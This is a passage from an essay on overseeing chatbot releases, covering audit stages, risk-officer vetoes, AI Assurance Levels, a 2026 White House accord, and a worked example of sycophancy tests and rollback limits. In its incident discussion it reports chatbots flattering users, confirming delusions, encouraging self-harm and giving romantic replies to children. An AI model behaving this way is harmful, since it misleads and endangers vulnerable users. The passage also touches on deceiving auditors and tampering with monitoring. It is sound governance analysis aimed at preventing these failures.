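4. Testing: They try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks.
5. Reflection: They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers.

Raji and colleagues apply the stages to two invented products. The first, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, works less well for some groups. The company could retrain it on more varied faces, turn the automatic trigger off by default and then approve it. The second helps officials screen reports of child abuse, and the company might cancel it because an error could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

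The auditors can recommend abandoning a product, but the company's leaders decide. The auditors also leave a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. Such a file might have recorded who approved the GPT-4o update.

The method suits a photo booth better than a general-purpose chatbot, because an audit's scope is much harder to define when people may use the product for almost anything. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. They call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", so a company could not repeat it in full for every edit to a system prompt.

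### Who should hold a veto?

In Schuett's version of the three lines model, the risk function challenges the product team but does not make the decisions. A company that gives its risk officer a veto therefore goes further than the model. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." A veto might likewise make product managers feel less responsible for a danger, because someone else has to approve the release.

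The GPT-4o update is still a good argument for a veto, because the testers who had doubts about it could only advise. To be independent, the risk officer would need pay that does not depend on usage figures and a guarantee that only the board can dismiss them.

A board committee has more authority than a risk officer but much less time, so its part-time directors could not review daily changes like those Microsoft made to Bing in 2023. They could decide on major new models and hear appeals when the risk officer refuses a release. Under this arrangement, a chief executive could delay a release but would need the committee's written consent to launch one that the risk officer had refused.

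A risk officer may refuse too often, because people will blame the officer for a harmful product but give little credit for a useful one. A quick appeal to the committee is a good remedy for that, but I know of none as good for a weak board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who overrule him risk losing their seats. A written record of each override would not prevent a bad decision there, but it would give auditors and courts evidence.

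### What outside auditors could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that independent auditors examine AI companies using confidential information. The audits would cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which most companies' safety frameworks omit. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

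| Level | What the auditor gets and does | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, including versions with safety filters off; some documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Practice may differ from the documents, and other systems may be worse |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to the system's internals, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments; repeats some of the company's tests | The company ran those tests as described and followed its approval process in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems or careful fraud |
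| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything; reviews major decisions as they happen | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major problem | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including surprise inspections and tests of hardware | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

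Companies had already tried audits at the lowest level when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year and depended on technology that was not ready.

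In a case like GPT-4o, an auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, would rely heavily on the company's own statements and might test the model without thinking to test for flattery. An auditor at AAL-2, the next level up, would read release records and interview staff, and so would have a good chance of learning that testers had objected and that no release test measured sycophancy.

But an audit finding can go out of date as soon as the company changes a prompt, filter or memory feature. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. They also want automatic monitoring of fast-changing features and new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A change that looked as minor as the April update might not trigger a review.

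Auditors also lack agreed tests. Schuett notes that no established method for auditing frontier AI existed when he wrote. Auditors can still check a company's own claims, since they need no industry standard to find out whether it ran a test or ignored the result, but they cannot certify on this basis that a chatbot is safe. Better tests may come from projects such as Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that use AI applications with outside testers. Sullivan and Craig Deckard discuss the pilot as a complement to model testing by government institutes.

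Companies could also mislead their auditors or choose lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. These safeguards are sensible, but most do not yet exist for AI.

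Access for outside researchers is also a problem if it depends on a company's goodwill. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that he has seen companies withdraw access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021, and Meta shut down its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Outsiders could still study public posts on social media, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. This makes a strong case for a legal right of access.

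### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted parts of this program by signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball does not list Microsoft as a signatory.

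Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, adds that an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the commitments, but the accord does not create a public authority with guaranteed access or penalties for companies that break their word. President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

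That may change. Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, a promise of independent audits could mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of full access, and outsiders need to know which before they rely on the results.

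### Controls for everyday changes

Directors and auditors see only a fraction of the changes a company makes to its chatbot, so most of the protection has to come from routine controls.

The company should review every change to the system prompt, filters, memory and reward signals. Software can enforce this by recording a digital fingerprint of each approved version, covering the model, its settings and all the standing instructions that reach it. If any of these later differs, the software does not connect the chatbot to the public. The check should cover the instructions as the model receives them, because other code can add lines that do not appear in the prompt file. Reviewers should also look at the combined weight of all reward signals based on users' approval, since two modest signals can together favor flattery.

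The company should also decide before a release what result would make it roll the version back, because managers can easily find reasons to tolerate a bad result once a product is popular. The version the company plans to restore should have passed the same tests. Otherwise, it may replace one flawed version with another, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Every incident report needs a named person who must answer it by a deadline. That person should know the code names of products still in testing. The Microsoft representative who read a complaint about Sydney apparently did not know them.

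Employees who object to a release need someone besides their own manager to report their concerns to. Schuett suggests that internal audit could take these reports, because it is independent of management but inside the company, so employees can discuss confidential work. The auditors could take the matter to the board. This is not a usual job for them, and it would not help if the board ignored them. The company should also promise to answer in writing before the release, because a later answer cannot prevent the harm.

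### An illustrative example: a warmer chatbot

The company and numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot handles 50 million conversations a day, and some users find it cold. The product team proposes a new reward signal for warmth and two extra sentences in the system prompt.

The company sorts changes into three classes. A minor change, such as a new button color, cannot affect the chatbot's replies. An ordinary change has a narrow effect on them, such as a different date format. A major change affects personality, memory, safety filters or what the training rewards. The warmer version is a major change, even if the product team expects users to barely notice it. Only the risk team can move a change to a lower class, so the people who want a quick launch cannot exempt themselves.

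Before any member of the public uses the new version, the company needs the following evidence:

| Question | Test | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Does it praise bad ideas? | It assesses 1,000 seriously flawed plans | It praises no more than 100 |
| Does it confirm delusions? | It holds 500 long conversations with simulated users, and psychiatrists check a sample | It confirms a delusion in no more than five |
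| Does it behave worse in ordinary use? | It writes new replies to 300,000 past messages | No known fault becomes twice as common |
| What have the tests missed? | Ten experienced testers use it for three days | Every written objection gets an answer or a new test |

The limits on praise and delusions are fixed numbers, so that flattery cannot creep up from one version to the next.

The head of product signs a statement that the evidence is complete and covers the exact version to be released. The risk officer decides whether to release the chatbot and signs that decision. Any of the ten testers can hold the release for five working days while staff measure the problem the tester raised. Only the board's risk committee can overrule the risk officer's refusal, and it has to record its reasons. Internal audit signs nothing, because it will later check whether everyone else followed the procedure.

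The first group consists of 20,000 adults who have agreed to try new versions. At about one conversation a day each, they produce 100,000 conversations in five days. An automated grader flags the current chatbot for endorsing a dangerous false belief in about 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The company will roll back the new version if the same grader flags 30 or more of the group's 100,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, a version that endorses such beliefs as often as the current one has about a 2% chance of reaching 30, and a version that does so twice as often has about a 96% chance. A single confirmed case of encouraging self-harm also triggers a rollback. The engineer on duty can roll back the new version without asking anyone.

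If the warmer version does double the rate, the first group will have about 20 more bad conversations than with the old version. A full launch would have caused about 10,000 more every day.

This first stage provides little evidence about the people most at risk. If OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT applies, the group includes only about 14 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The next stage, with a million users for two weeks, would include about 700. The risk officer decides again before that stage and before the full launch.

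The whole process takes about a month, so one objection is that review delays useful products. The delay matters very little to users if a new version only changes the chatbot's tone, but it matters more if the version also improves medical answers or fixes a security flaw. The company can reduce the harm from delay by letting staff restore an approved version or tighten a filter immediately, with a review the next day. Schuett adds that rushed releases can be expensive, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument is only moderately strong, because most flawed releases cost their makers far less, and a company that waits may lose users to one that does not.

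### Can a company learn only by releasing?

Developers often argue that some faults appear only when the public uses a product. This is partly right, since developers have discovered some abilities of their models long after release, as Schuett notes. Microsoft's Craig Deckard told Sullivan that because money and staff are limited, companies must decide deliberately what role testing should play before and after release.

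Critics object that the public is then harmed before anyone learns the lesson. Raji and colleagues point out that outside audits usually take place after a system has harmed people. Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, similarly told Vellante that society expects power plants to have adequate safety procedures and does not rely on lawsuits after a nuclear meltdown.

The need to learn from users justifies a small release more easily than a full one. In the example above, 20,000 users are enough to reveal that the fault has doubled, and exposing everyone else would mostly add harm. The company also has to pay attention to what it learns, as Microsoft failed to do with the complaints about Sydney. A small release is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm, such as a suicide, so the company should first test for such dangers as well as it can with simulated users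 and past cases.

### Which failures would these steps have caught?

| Failure | Step most likely to have caught it | Step that would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Red teaming, then a small first group | A trial with only friendly users |
| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Software that refuses an unapproved version | A yearly audit |
| Bing, February 2023 | Incident reports that reach the person deciding on the launch | Short test conversations |
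| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A sycophancy test and a tester's power to hold the release | An A/B test of what users like |
| Grok's unauthorized prompt, May 2025 | Software that refuses an unapproved prompt | A written rule requiring review |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | A check of all the instructions reaching the model | Review of prompt edits alone |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | A child safety specialist with a veto over the rules | Tests of whether chatbots obey the rules |
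| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Red teaming for known misuse, and a veto | A check for unapproved changes |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | A broader set of tests and a small first group | The narrower tests that Anthropic ran |

The steps would work best against the India test and the two Grok prompt failures. In each case, the public got something nobody had properly approved, and software can detect a lack of proper approval without judging whether a reply is harmful. The employee who bypassed xAI's review in May 2025 might have bypassed the software too, so the company would have to prevent any one person from both changing a prompt and approving the change.

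The GPT-4o update would probably have failed a sycophancy test. If OpenAI had not thought of that test, letting a tester hold the release would have been a useful backup. Releasing the update to a small group of users first would have helped less if OpenAI had watched only their ratings.

It is less certain that such oversight would have helped with Bing. A short trial might not have included a conversation as long as Kevin Roose's. The complaints from India were better evidence, but a manager who feared losing to ChatGPT might have dismissed them as rare. A risk officer with a veto would have had a reasonable chance of delaying the launch, especially given OpenAI's reported warning.

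Before releasing Grok's image editing, xAI mainly needed someone willing and able to block the release. A risk officer whom the chief executive could dismiss might not have blocked it.

Meta's rules are the hardest case. An outside auditor who only checked Meta's conduct against its policies would have found nothing wrong with a romantic reply to a child, because the policies allowed it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check companies against the law and industry best practice, and an auditor who did so would almost certainly have objected to the passage allowing such replies. But the auditor could only have reported it to Meta's leaders, who had already heard their own safety staff object to romantic chatbots for minors.
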